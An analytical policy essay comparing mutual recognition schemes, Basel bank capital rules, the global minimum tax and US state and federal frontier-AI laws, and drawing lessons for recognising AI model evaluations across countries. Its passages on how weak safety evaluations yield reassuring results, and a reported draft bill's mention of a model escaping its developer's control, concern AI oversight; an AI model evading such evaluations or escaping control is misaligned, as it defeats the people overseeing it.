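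Australia and New Zealand could adopt mutual recognition because they trusted each other's regulators and had similar incomes, legal traditions and safety goals. Even so, the arrangement doesn't cover farm chemicals, some high-risk foods or gaming machines. It began with special exemptions for five difficult groups of goods, including medicines, hazardous chemicals, road vehicles and gas appliances, and the governments made those exemptions permanent in 2010. The two countries also planned a joint medicines regulator but later abandoned the plan, according to *Landmark agreement to achieve world standards in therapeutic products*, a page from Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA.

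A government that objects to a product can temporarily suspend recognition of it. Ministers from all the participating governments then decide whether to set a common standard, which binds everyone if two-thirds agree. Each serious disagreement can therefore produce a floor for the product in dispute. In practice, governments often banned products without starting the procedure, which made the bans unenforceable.

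Australia used the exemptions to protect a strict tobacco law it passed in 2023. In August 2025 a notice in the New Zealand Gazette (2025) extended a temporary exemption for the law, and in November another Gazette notice added the law to the permanent list, replacing an older tobacco entry. Without an exemption, cigarettes that met only New Zealand's rules could have undercut the Australian law.

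MBIE describes the bar for new exemptions as high, but the list has grown. The Productivity Commission's *Mutual recognition schemes* (2015), a review by the Australian government's economic advisory body, covered this arrangement and a similar one among the Australian states. It found that both were generally working well but their benefits were at risk of eroding. Regulators did not always apply recognition as required, the committee supervising recognition was "virtually defunct", and permanent exemptions had multiplied. The evidence that the arrangement increased trade is mostly qualitative, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

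The arrangements also cover licensed occupations, where the fear of lax certifiers has some support. A worker can get a license in the state with the easiest requirements and then have a stricter state recognize it, which Australians call "shopping and hopping". The real estate industry's REIA (2015) claimed that this explained most applications for recognition in its field, though established agents have an interest in saying so. The Productivity Commission's draft report found that complaints about particular goods and occupations were few and did not show a systemic problem. Where a concern about shopping and hopping was legitimate, the commission advised governments to refer the license requirements to a council of ministers. Hawker Britton's *Review of Australia's mutual recognition schemes for workers*, a lobbying firm's summary of a more recent official review, lists the practice among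 that review's interim findings.

### Transatlantic data transfers

EU law generally lets companies send personal data abroad only if it stays protected there. The European Commission can declare a country's protection "adequate", and companies can then send data there freely. This is a one-way recognition of foreign rules, and the Commission has granted it to the United States three times.

Under the first arrangement, Safe Harbor, adopted in 2000, American companies certified that they followed a set of privacy principles, and the US Federal Trade Commission could punish those that broke their promise. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that Facebook was sending his data where American surveillance could reach it, and in October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck the arrangement down. It held that "adequate"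 protection means protection essentially equivalent to the EU's, and that the European Commission had never established that American law provided this.

Privacy Shield replaced Safe Harbor in 2016, adding written assurances about surveillance and an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle complaints. In July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down too, finding that American surveillance was not limited to what was strictly necessary and that the ombudsperson could not bind the intelligence agencies. The court gave no grace period to the more than 5,000 companies relying on the arrangement. Many used standard contracts instead, but in 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion over data it had transferred under such contracts.

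The present arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. It relies on an order by President Biden that limits surveillance and creates a review court for complaints from Europeans. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the framework, and the EU's General Court rejected his case in September 2025. The judges assessed the framework as it stood in 2023, before the Trump administration removed the Democratic members of a surveillance oversight board in January 2025 and left it without a quorum. At the start of 2026, the framework was still in force and Latombe's appeal to the Court of Justice was pending. A future president could also revoke Biden's order.

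The Commission was under commercial pressure to find American privacy protection good enough, and twice it did so without legal support. OSHA and the FDA had refused recognition before it took full effect, which somewhat inconvenienced exporters. The Commission granted recognition first, and companies built their businesses on it before a court took it away. None of the three arrangements changed the underlying problem, which was that the United States had no general federal privacy law and gave foreigners weak protection from surveillance.

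### Recognizing AI evaluations

Countries have barely begun to recognize each other's AI tests. Under the EU AI Act, certifiers from another country can do the work of notified bodies if that country has an agreement with the EU and the certifiers meet equivalent requirements. This applies only to high-risk systems that need an outside certifier, not to the duties on general-purpose models, which the Commission enforces itself.

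Most proposals for going further put common standards first. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) proposes using certification to connect different regimes, partly to stop firms from choosing the most convenient regulator. Its plan for governments schedules trust and verification systems for years three and four and cross-border integration for years four and five. The FDA took about as long to assess Europe's drug inspectorates, but few tests of AI models stay useful for five years.

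Many governments have set up AI safety or security institutes, whose technical staff evaluate models. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes that, to move faster, institutes in a smaller group of like-minded countries set shared standards for themselves, including safety thresholds for frontier models. It suggests that the United States and China start with something less contentious, such as incident response plans.

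The institutes have already tested models together. In late 2024 the American and British institutes both evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before release. A wider network, launched that November with ten members, has run joint exercises to compare methods:

- In the first, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could change the results.
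- The second covered two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in ten languages, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. It compared automated grading with human grading and found that the reliability of the automated graders varied.
- The third tested AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, for data leaks, fraud and hacking ability. The organizers concentrated on how to run such tests rather than on how the models scored.

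These exercises resemble the mutual audits of 2014 to 2017 more than the recognition that followed. They show where the institutes' methods disagree, which the institutes would need to know before relying on each other, but they give no result legal effect. A developer whose model the British institute has tested still has to meet the EU's evaluation duty separately.

Governments have also published "crosswalks" that map their frameworks to one another. The US standards agency NIST has produced them with Singapore and Japan for its AI Risk Management Framework. A company can look up which parts of Singapore's testing framework correspond to which parts of NIST's, and reuse some of its paperwork. But both frameworks are voluntary, and a crosswalk shows only that two documents address the same topic, which one might cover with a test and the other with a written policy.

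### Does recognition reward the laxest certifier?

The record supports the fear that applicants will seek out lenient certifiers, but only where they can choose their certifier, certifiers differ in strictness, and the saving is worth the trouble of going elsewhere. All three conditions sometimes hold for people seeking licenses in Australia. Trade in goods between Australia and New Zealand has produced less evidence of the problem, but the two countries already had similar rules and excluded most dangerous products from their agreement. Governments rarely recognize partners they distrust, so existing agreements probably understate what would happen if they did.

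Shared rules don't always prevent certification failures. The certifier for PIP, a French breast implant maker, applied the same European law as its competitors and still missed the company's fraud for years. The shared minimum has to cover how certifiers work as well as what products must achieve, as it eventually did for drug inspections.

This matters more for AI because a weak evaluation of a dangerous ability usually produces a reassuring result. One team might prompt a model for a day and conclude that it can't break into a company's network, while another might spend a month building tools for it and find that it can. Both reports would be honest, but the developer would prefer the first. Where testing is voluntary, developers can also choose which institute gets access, and an institute that depends on their goodwill is in a similar position to PIP's certifier. A floor for evaluators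 could therefore set a minimum amount of effort, require access to versions of the model without safeguards, and make testers disclose the methods they tried.

An importing government could also keep the right to repeat any test it accepts, as the EU and the FDA do with drug factories. It wouldn't need to use this right often. In the earlier example, the lax test saves the developer 3 compared with the full one. If the government repeats one accepted evaluation in ten, and always catches a missing check when it does, losing market access has to cost the developer more than 30 to deter it from using the lax test. A large market could easily impose a loss that size, but a small country that needs the model more than the developer needs its customers would struggle to.

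## Bank capital rules and the global minimum tax

Two financial regimes set a minimum that participants may exceed, whereas trade agreements mostly leave governments free to protect people too little. Bank supervisors agreed in 1988 on the minimum capital an international bank must hold, and since 2024 a growing group of governments has made large companies pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits in each country. Neither regime has a court like the EU's, so each enforces its minimum in other ways.

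### Eight of capital for every hundred of loans

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its shareholders have invested plus the profits it has kept, which it never has to repay. The rest of its funding comes from deposits and other borrowing. If a bank has lent 100, using 8 of capital and 92 of borrowed money, its borrowers can default on 8 before its depositors and lenders lose anything.

Shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do, so capital costs a bank more than borrowing. Suppose shareholders want 10 percent a year and borrowing costs 3 percent. Funding a loan of 100 then costs 0.80 + 2.76 = 3.56 a year with 8 of capital, and 0.40 + 2.88 = 3.28 with 4. A bank whose country requires only 4 can lend more than a quarter of a percentage point more cheaply, which is enough to win a large corporate loan. The real gap is smaller, because investors accept lower returns from a safer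 bank. But a country that requires less still helps its banks win business abroad, and if one of them fails, foreign banks that lent to it share the losses.

Governors of the main central banks set up the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, at the end of 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt disturbed currency markets. When the Latin American debt crisis began in the early 1980s, the committee worried that large banks' capital ratios were falling as their risks grew. It wrote the 1988 accord to address this problem and to remove a source of "competitive inequality" between countries.

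The United States wanted an accord because Congress had told American regulators in 1983 to set capital requirements and press other countries to do the same, and because American banks were complaining about Japanese rivals with much thinner capital. In January 1987 the American and British authorities agreed on a common standard. Japanese banks wanted to do business in New York and London, and the prospect of having to meet that standard there helped bring Japan into a wider deal. Banks had until the end of 1992 to comply, and nearly every country with internationally active banks eventually adopted the rule.

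The minimum is 8 percent of "risk-weighted" assets, so safer assets need less capital. Under the 1988 weights, a bank with 300 of assets might have calculated its minimum like this:

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Weighted amount | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to companies | 100 | 100% | 100 | 8 |
| Home mortgages | 100 | 50% | 50 | 4 |
| Bonds of a rich country's government | 100 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
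| Total | 300 | | 150 | 12 |

The risk weights turned out to be the weak point of the capital rules. From the late 1990s, supervisors let banks use their own models to calculate some of their risks, and a model that halves an asset's weight also halves the capital required for it. During the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, investors stopped believing the ratios that banks reported, and the committee's own studies found worrying differences in how banks calculated them. In 2017 the committee agreed on an "output floor", which prevents a bank's own models from bringing its weighted assets below 72.5 percent of what the standard formula gives. If the formula gives 100 and the bank's model gives 50, the bank must use 72.5 and hold at least 5.8 of capital instead of 4.

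### Stricter rules for some banks and some countries

After the crisis the committee added layers above the 8 percent. Every bank should hold a further 2.5 points, and a bank that dips into that layer has to limit its dividends and bonuses. Globally systemic banks, whose failure could damage the whole financial system, hold between 1 and 3.5 points more, depending on factors such as their size and their links to other banks. A bank with a 2-point surcharge therefore needs 12.5 of capital for 100 of fully weighted loans. The World Economic Forum's *Why Europe should comply with new banking rules* (2014) counted 30 globally systemic banks, 14 of them based in the EU and 8 in the United States.

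Countries may go higher still, as Switzerland did after the state had to rescue UBS in 2008. A 2011 law required UBS and Credit Suisse to work toward total capital of 19 percent by 2019, well above the international minimum. The two banks were so large relative to the Swiss economy that Swiss taxpayers had far more to lose from a failure than American taxpayers had from the failure of any one American bank.

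Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023 although it comfortably met its capital requirements. Customers were withdrawing money faster than the bank could raise cash, and capital protects a bank against losses on its loans much better than against a run. UBS took over Credit Suisse with state support. In June 2025 the Swiss government proposed making UBS hold about $26 billion more capital, mainly to back its foreign subsidiaries in full, and UBS objected that this would put it at a disadvantage against foreign competitors.

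Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef fell on foreign farmers, whereas Switzerland's extra capital requirements fall mostly on Swiss banks, and foreign banks can still lend to Swiss companies. Local extensions of this kind cause little fragmentation. But they make a country's own industry less competitive, so its government is less tempted to adopt them as disguised protection and more tempted to drop them.

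### Grades, investors and host countries

Members of the Basel Committee promise to apply its standards in full to their internationally active banks, but no court enforces that promise. Since 2012, teams of supervisors have instead compared each member's rules with the standards and published a grade of compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant.

A preliminary review in 2012 found the EU's draft rules "materially non-compliant" in two important respects, and according to Fox Business' *Basel slams EU implementation of bank capital rules*, the finding was poorly received in Brussels. In December 2014 the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014) graded 14 components of the final rules, finding eight compliant and four largely compliant. The EU's rules on banks' own credit-risk models were materially non-compliant,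 chiefly because of how they treated loans to companies, small businesses and governments. Its rules on derivatives were non-compliant because they exempted some contracts from a capital charge. The EU's overall grade was materially non-compliant, while the United States got "largely compliant" the same day, Central Banking's *Basel Committee* reported.

The European Commission's *Statement On Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment Of Basel III implementation* (2014) welcomed the assessment but noted that the EU applied rules designed for large international banks to all 8,000 of its banks. That is a fair reason to treat small banks more gently, but it doesn't explain why the largest banks should get the same exemptions. The think tank Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* argued that the European Central Bank could close part of the gap between EU rules and Basel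 III by itself. EU lawmakers nevertheless kept the derivatives exemption and the discount for small-business loans when they next rewrote the rules.

Peer review had some effect. Many countries amended their rules while the reviewers were at work, presumably because fixing a detail was easier than explaining a bad grade. Publicity worked less well on a large member's deliberate deviations when its banks and borrowers valued them. The grades cover only the text of the rules. Reviewers don't judge how strictly supervisors apply them or whether the banks have enough capital.

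Investors care more about banks' capital than about compliance grades. After the 2014 finding, the rating agency Fitch said that European banks' capital had strengthened notably despite the EU's poor grade, and that the remaining problem was whether their risk weights were consistent and credible (*EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch*, The Global Treasurer, 2014). A bank with a low capital ratio pays more to borrow, whatever its government permits, so a lax rule helps it less. This pressure depends on outsiders being able to compare banks' capital ratios.

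Host countries have stronger powers. In 1991 regulators closed BCCI, a fraudulent bank that had divided its business between jurisdictions so that no supervisor saw all of it. The Basel Committee's 1992 minimum standards then allowed a host country to restrict or refuse a foreign bank whose home supervision was inadequate. The United States already had a similar law, and since 2016 it has made the largest foreign banks put their American subsidiaries under a holding company that meets American capital rules. A bank can still benefit from lax rules at home, but those rules don't lower the capital requirements for its American subsidiaries.

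### Waiting for the United States

The output floor is part of the final Basel III reforms. The Basel Committee first wanted members to start applying these reforms in 2022, then gave them an extra year because of the pandemic. ORX's *Prudential Regulation Authority confirms final Basel 3.1 rules* lists Australia, Brazil, Canada, the EU, Japan, South Africa and Switzerland among the jurisdictions that have implemented them. The United States had not finished its rules at the start of December 2026.

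In 2023 American regulators published a version much stricter than the international text, which they estimated would raise large banks' capital requirements by 16 percent. The law firm Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) attributes its failure to opposition from Congress, the banking industry and governors of the Federal Reserve. A softer version in 2024, which would have raised requirements by 9 percent for the largest banks, also failed. In December 2025 nearly all the Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee asked the regulators for rules that protect bank safety "without unnecessarily restricting credit".

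The regulators started again in March 2026. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026), they expect total capital in the banking system to fall modestly but remain well above its level before the financial crisis. The United States would adopt the last part of a stricter global standard while lowering its own requirements overall. This need not break the Basel rules, since a country above a floor may move down toward it. The proposal would also change how the Federal Reserve calculates its surcharge on systemic banks, which had been stricter than the Basel version. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) noted that the text set no date for compliance. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, the Federal Reserve's head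 of supervision, Michelle Bowman, testified on 1 December 2026 that the Federal Reserve expected to finish "shortly", but gave no date.

Britain and the EU have adjusted their timetables to the American one. Britain had planned to start in January 2026, but in January 2025 it postponed the start by a year because of the American delays, as the financial magazine IFR reported. Its regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), published final rules in January 2026. They take effect on 1 January 2027, except for the rules on banks' own models of trading risk, which start in 2028. The government explained that moving before other jurisdictions would burden British firms with extra cost and complexity, according to a summary by Regulation Tomorrow (2026). The EU has applied most of the package since January 2025, but it twice postponed the trading-risk part, to January 2027, so that its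 banks would not face the new rules long before their American competitors.

Trading moves more easily between London, Paris and New York than any other part of banking, so a strict country has the most to lose there by acting alone. Mortgages and small-business loans stay where the customers are, and Britain did not delay its rules on those past 2027 to wait for Washington. Part of the case for delaying the trading rules was practical, since a global bank would otherwise have to run different models in different places. But one large member's hesitation lowered the floor for others in trading.

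### How a minimum tax removes the reward for undercutting

Tax offers a clearer example of undercutting than banking. A company can often book profits in a country where it has few employees, for instance by having a subsidiary there own its patents. The OECD's *Minimum Tax Implementation Handbook (Pillar Two)* (2023) says that this put pressure on governments to cut their rates and led to "the so-called race to the bottom". In response, more than 135 jurisdictions agreed in October 2021 that a multinational group with annual revenue of at least €750 million must pay an effective rate of at least 15 percent in every country where it operates.

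If a group earns a profit of 100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 percent, it pays 5 million there. That rate is 10 points below the floor, so the group owes a "top-up" of 10 million. The low-tax country may collect the 10 million itself through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the country where the group's parent company is based collects it under the "income inclusion rule". If the parent's country has no such rule, other countries where the group has subsidiaries can collect it under the "undertaxed profits rule", for example by disallowing deductions.

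| Situation | The group pays | The low-tax country gets | Other governments get |
|---|---|---|---|
| No global floor | 5 million | 5 million | 0 |
| Floor, and the low-tax country does nothing | 15 million | 5 million | 10 million |
| Floor, and the low-tax country adds its own top-up | 15 million | 15 million | 0 |

Without the floor, a low-tax country that raised its rate to 15 percent could expect the group to move its profits to another country that charged 5. With the floor, the group pays 15 million wherever it books its profits. A government that keeps its rate at 5 percent no longer attracts the group and lets other governments collect the other 10 million, so it has good reason to raise its rate and collect that money itself.

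The design also makes enforcement profitable. The government that enforces the floor earns 10 million by doing so, and it doesn't need the low-tax country's consent. By contrast, when the United States punished the EU over beef hormones, it put duties on goods that Americans wanted to buy.

Countries can therefore stay out without undermining the system. Members of the group that negotiated the rules don't have to adopt them, but they must accept that others apply them. By May 2026, the OECD (2026) had listed 44 jurisdictions with the parent-country rule and 50 with a domestic top-up tax, including the Bahamas. OECD recognition determines which country's tax comes first. The Liechtenstein government told its parliament that the country had to adopt the latest changes to the rules to keep its qualified status. A government that loses this status can lose revenue, a more serious consequence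 than the embarrassment of a bad grade from the Basel Committee.

Speck (2026) reports in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* that the former tax havens Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls, although people had feared that multinationals would leave. Speck also asks whether countries will now compete in other ways.

They have room to. The floor covers only profit beyond a "carve-out" linked to real activity, so the formula is

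top-up = (15% − effective rate) × (profit − carve-out).

The carve-out will eventually be 5 percent of local payroll plus 5 percent of buildings and equipment. If the group in the example has 200 million of each, the carve-out exempts 20 million of its profit and the top-up tax falls from 10 million to 8 million.

Governments can also charge the full rate and hand money back. If a country taxes the 100 million at 15 percent and pays the group a 10 million cash grant, the rules count the grant as income, so the effective rate is 15/110, or 13.6 percent. Ignoring the carve-out, the top-up is 1.5 million, compared with 10 million for a tax cut of the same size. Since January 2026 the rules have also let groups count some tax incentives as if they were tax paid, up to a cap that is usually 5.5 percent of local payroll or depreciation. With a payroll of 200 million the cap is 11 million, so a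 10 million credit for local spending might trigger no top-up.

The floor thus does much more to stop countries from competing for profits shifted on paper than for factories. That limit may be reasonable, since a factory brings jobs, while a patent box mostly moves tax revenue from one country to another. But rich countries can afford bigger grants to attract factories than poor ones can.

### The exemption for American groups

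The United States took part in the 2021 deal but never adopted the global rules. It had its own minimum taxes, and many in Congress objected to foreign governments taxing American companies on profits earned in the United States or in third countries. In 2025 Congress considered "section 899", which would have put extra taxes on residents of countries whose taxes the United States judged to discriminate against American companies.

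On 28 June 2025 the G7 (2025) announced an understanding to exempt corporate groups with American parents from the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, on the grounds that American law already subjected them to minimum taxes. The G7 also called the removal of section 899 "crucial", and Dawn's *G7 agrees to avoid higher taxes for US companies* described the exemption as a response to Washington's agreement to drop that section.

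In January 2026 all 147 members of the wider negotiating group accepted a "side-by-side" arrangement. Under the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026), a country qualifies for exemption if, among other things, its corporate tax rate is at least 20 percent, it has a 15 percent minimum tax based on companies' accounts, and it taxes its companies' foreign income broadly. The conditions don't name the United States, but they fit American law closely, and the accounting firm RSM noted that only the United States met them when the deal came out. Other countries can apply in 2027 or 2028.

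The conditions are based on whether companies pay enough tax on their combined foreign profits, while the ordinary rules apply to each country separately. If an American group and a French group each earn 100 million in a country that taxes them at 5 percent and 100 million in Germany at 30 percent, each pays 35 million in foreign tax. The French group owes a further 10 million on its low-tax profit, but the American group may owe nothing more because it has paid an average of 17.5 percent.

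That advantage disappears if the low-tax country has its own top-up tax, which still applies to American groups. Then both groups pay 45 million. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* presents the renewed priority for domestic top-up taxes as what other governments got in return for the exemption.

The bargain leaves a gap, because no other country now collects the top-up tax when a low-tax country taxes an American group below the minimum. This makes low taxes attractive to American groups again. A country can't exempt only American groups from its own top-up tax and keep its qualified status, since it has to treat all groups alike. If it repealed the tax, it would lose revenue from every group, and other governments would collect what the non-American groups owed. So a low-tax country that hosts groups from many countries has a good reason to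 keep the tax, while one that depends mainly on American companies might reconsider. Governments have promised to review the evidence by 2029, including whether profits are moving to low-tax countries without a top-up tax.

The United States therefore used the threat of a tax of its own to get its companies exempted from the two collection rules that could reach them from abroad. Most of the global minimum tax rules survived because fifty countries could still collect within their own borders, and because the United States already taxed its companies at close to the minimum. The exemption would have done much more damage if American law had imposed no minimum at all.

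### Copying the designs for AI

Both regimes depend on a number that supervisors can check, but no such number exists for the safety of an AI model. Officials can estimate how much computing power a developer used for training, and the EU AI Act uses that to identify the developers with the heaviest duties. Like the minimum tax's €750 million revenue threshold, computing power determines who must follow the rule, but it doesn't show whether they comply.

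The nearest equivalent of bank capital would be insurance or money that a developer has to set aside for the harm its models do. That could work for accidents of an ordinary size, and a developer with a risky model would pay more, but it would do little about a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. The output floor may be more useful to copy. Developers running their own safety tests, like banks using their own risk models, can choose the method that gives the most favorable result, so a rule could limit how much safer a developer may rate its model than a standard outside test does. The extra layer for systemic banks, on which the organization ICT4Peace has modeled a plan for AI, needs less measurement. Regulators only have to identify the few developers whose failures would hurt many countries and give them stricter duties.

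A global floor also needs someone who can collect the shortfall or exclude those who fall below it. Suppose proper testing of a model costs 50 million and the developer's home country lets it skip the tests. If the countries that buy the model charged the developer 50 million between them, the developer would save nothing by skipping the tests, just as the group in the tax example saves nothing in a low-tax country. But unlike a top-up tax, which collects the missing tax, the fee would leave the model untested. The buying countries would have to spend the money on testing the model themselves and keep it out until it passed.

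Countries setting AI safety rules could copy the order in which they collect the global minimum tax. The developer's home country would have the first right to test a model, for a fee, and a country with a large market could step in if it didn't. The home country would then have a reason to build up its own testers, since it would lose fees and influence by being lax. This would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, since there may be no sales to charge and no company that needs permission.

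The hardest condition to meet is that the strongest country needs a reason to join. In 1988 the United States already had capital rules and wanted Japanese banks to bear the same cost. In the tax negotiations, it already had its own minimum tax and wanted other countries to recognize it. In both cases the domestic rule gave American companies an interest in the rules other countries adopted. An American law on frontier models could do the same, because developers that had to meet it would want their foreign rivals to meet it too. Other countries might then accept the American law as equivalent, as they did with the American minimum tax.

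An exemption of that kind would need stricter terms for AI. The conditions would have to hold for each model, because nine carefully tested models don't make up for a tenth that helps someone build a weapon. Averaging is acceptable in tax because a 30 percent rate in Germany can make up for 5 percent elsewhere. The home country would also have to report any weakening of its law. The side-by-side deal requires this within three months, but a new generation of models may arrive sooner.

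The United States and China are also each strong enough to refuse a global floor on AI safety. Japan gave way on bank capital partly because its banks wanted to operate in New York and London. But Chinese AI developers have a huge market at home, many of them give their models away, and neither government is likely to treat the most capable systems as ordinary exports. Each would need to believe that the other was really running the tests, which can't be confirmed from a published ratio or a tax return.

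## United States: state AI laws and federal preemption

American states can write their own AI rules, but Congress can overrule them, whereas the countries in the tax and banking agreements have no legislature above them. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law displaces any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject at all. Lawyers call this preemption, and it comes in two main kinds.

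Floor preemption displaces only weaker state rules. The federal health-privacy law, for example, lets states protect patients' records more strictly than it requires. Ceiling preemption, like maximum harmonization in the EU, also displaces stricter state rules. The Federal Meat Inspection Act bars states from adding to federal requirements for slaughterhouses, and in 2012 the Supreme Court relied on it to set aside a California law against slaughtering pigs that could not walk.

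At the start of December 2026, several states had passed safety laws for frontier models, but Congress had not. Most of the debate in Washington was about which kind of preemption a federal law should contain.

### Two rulebooks for cars

California set the country's first limits on exhaust fumes in the 1960s because Los Angeles had severe smog. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own standards for new cars, with an exception for any state that had adopted standards before 30 March 1966, which meant only California.

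California must ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver each time. The agency must grant it unless California was arbitrary in judging its standards at least as protective as the federal ones, does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or gives carmakers too little time to develop the technology. Since 1977, other states have been able to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly.

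Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of rules, however many states want strict ones. California has also acted first on some problems. In 2002 its legislature ordered limits on greenhouse gases from cars, and federal limits followed, starting with the 2012 model year. California then agreed to accept cars that met the federal limits.

The arrangement depends on who controls the EPA. The agency refused California's greenhouse gas waiver under President Bush, granted it under Obama, withdrew it under Trump and restored it under Biden. In 2025 Congress canceled three newer waivers, including one for a rule requiring all new cars sold in California from 2035 to be electric, hydrogen or plug-in hybrid. Congress used a law that lets a simple majority cancel recent agency rules, although the Senate parliamentarian and the government's auditors had concluded that waivers were not rules. Trump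 signed the resolutions in June 2025, and California and ten other states sued the same day.

Congress could copy the Clean Air Act's limit of two rulebooks, one federal and one Californian, for AI, but a state would struggle to meet the Act's "compelling and extraordinary conditions" test. California could point to its own smog to justify separate vehicle emission rules, but opponents of its greenhouse gas rules argued that climate change affects the whole world. The dangers of a frontier model aren't specific to one state or one EU country either.

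### The state laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, applies from 1 January 2027. The Illinois legislature passed a third law, SB 315, in 2026.

All three cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The strictest duties apply to "large" developers, those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, notes that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above the computing threshold, made by xAI and OpenAI. Developers rarely publish how much computing they use, so the true number of models was probably higher.

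A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and protects its model weights. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

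| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours or 15 days (sources differ) |
| Outside audit | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | Same as California | Required |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regular filings on ownership | No | Yes | Yes |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

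The Illinois reporting deadline is 72 hours according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* but 15 days according to CSIS. All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when people are in imminent danger.

These laws mostly require what leading developers already did voluntarily. Each developer decides how much risk is acceptable, and California can then penalize a developer for breaking the framework it published. The penalties are small, since a $1 million fine is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest developer that counts as "large." A developer can't avoid New York's law by moving to Texas, because the law also covers models that people use in New York.

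Earlier proposals were stricter. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and no later state bill that CSIS examined includes this requirement. Lawmakers added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. New York also dropped the evaluation requirement, while Illinois kept it.

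### Federal action against state laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed banning states from regulating AI for ten years. The plan included no federal safety rules to replace the state ones, so it would have restricted states without setting a national minimum. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. In December 2025 he signed an order that set up a task force to challenge these laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration considers onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt burdensome state AI laws and create a light national framework.

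An order by itself can't displace a state law. The privacy group EPIC has contested each federal preemption move since that December. It holds that agencies can't displace state laws either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right unless Congress has given an agency authority over the subject. The task force therefore has to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution.

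One constitutional argument against state AI laws is that they burden interstate trade. That argument has looked weak since 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. Free speech may be a better argument. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report on how they moderate certain kinds of content, and AI developers could object to compulsory safety reports on similar grounds. The threat to withhold federal funding could make a poorer state hesitate even if it wouldn't hold up in court.

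The administration became more worried about frontier models in April 2026, after Anthropic reported that its Mythos model could find thousands of software flaws by itself. According to CSIS, the White House considered reviewing models before release but in June created only a voluntary program.

### The bills in Congress

That month Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It copied most of the duties in the state laws and added audits every six months by licensed outside organizations. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation. In exchange, the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still regulate how companies offer and use AI.

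It can be hard to tell whether a state law regulates AI development. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum says a chatbot law might do so if it forces a company to change how it trains or tests its model before release. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois were the most likely to be preempted, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also found.

The draft would have replaced some state rules with weaker ones. California makes developers of every size publish summaries of their training data, and the draft would have replaced this rule with reporting by frontier developers only, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). The office also said voluntary standards would have replaced part of a California law on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video. The legal institute LawAI called the draft the best federal attempt so far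 but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

In July the sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which bases a developer's duties on its size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it would still set uniform national standards for audits, transparency and incident reports, though its preemption is narrower than the first draft's. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, had been concerned about the first draft but called the revised bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

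On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them if the fee did not depend on the result.

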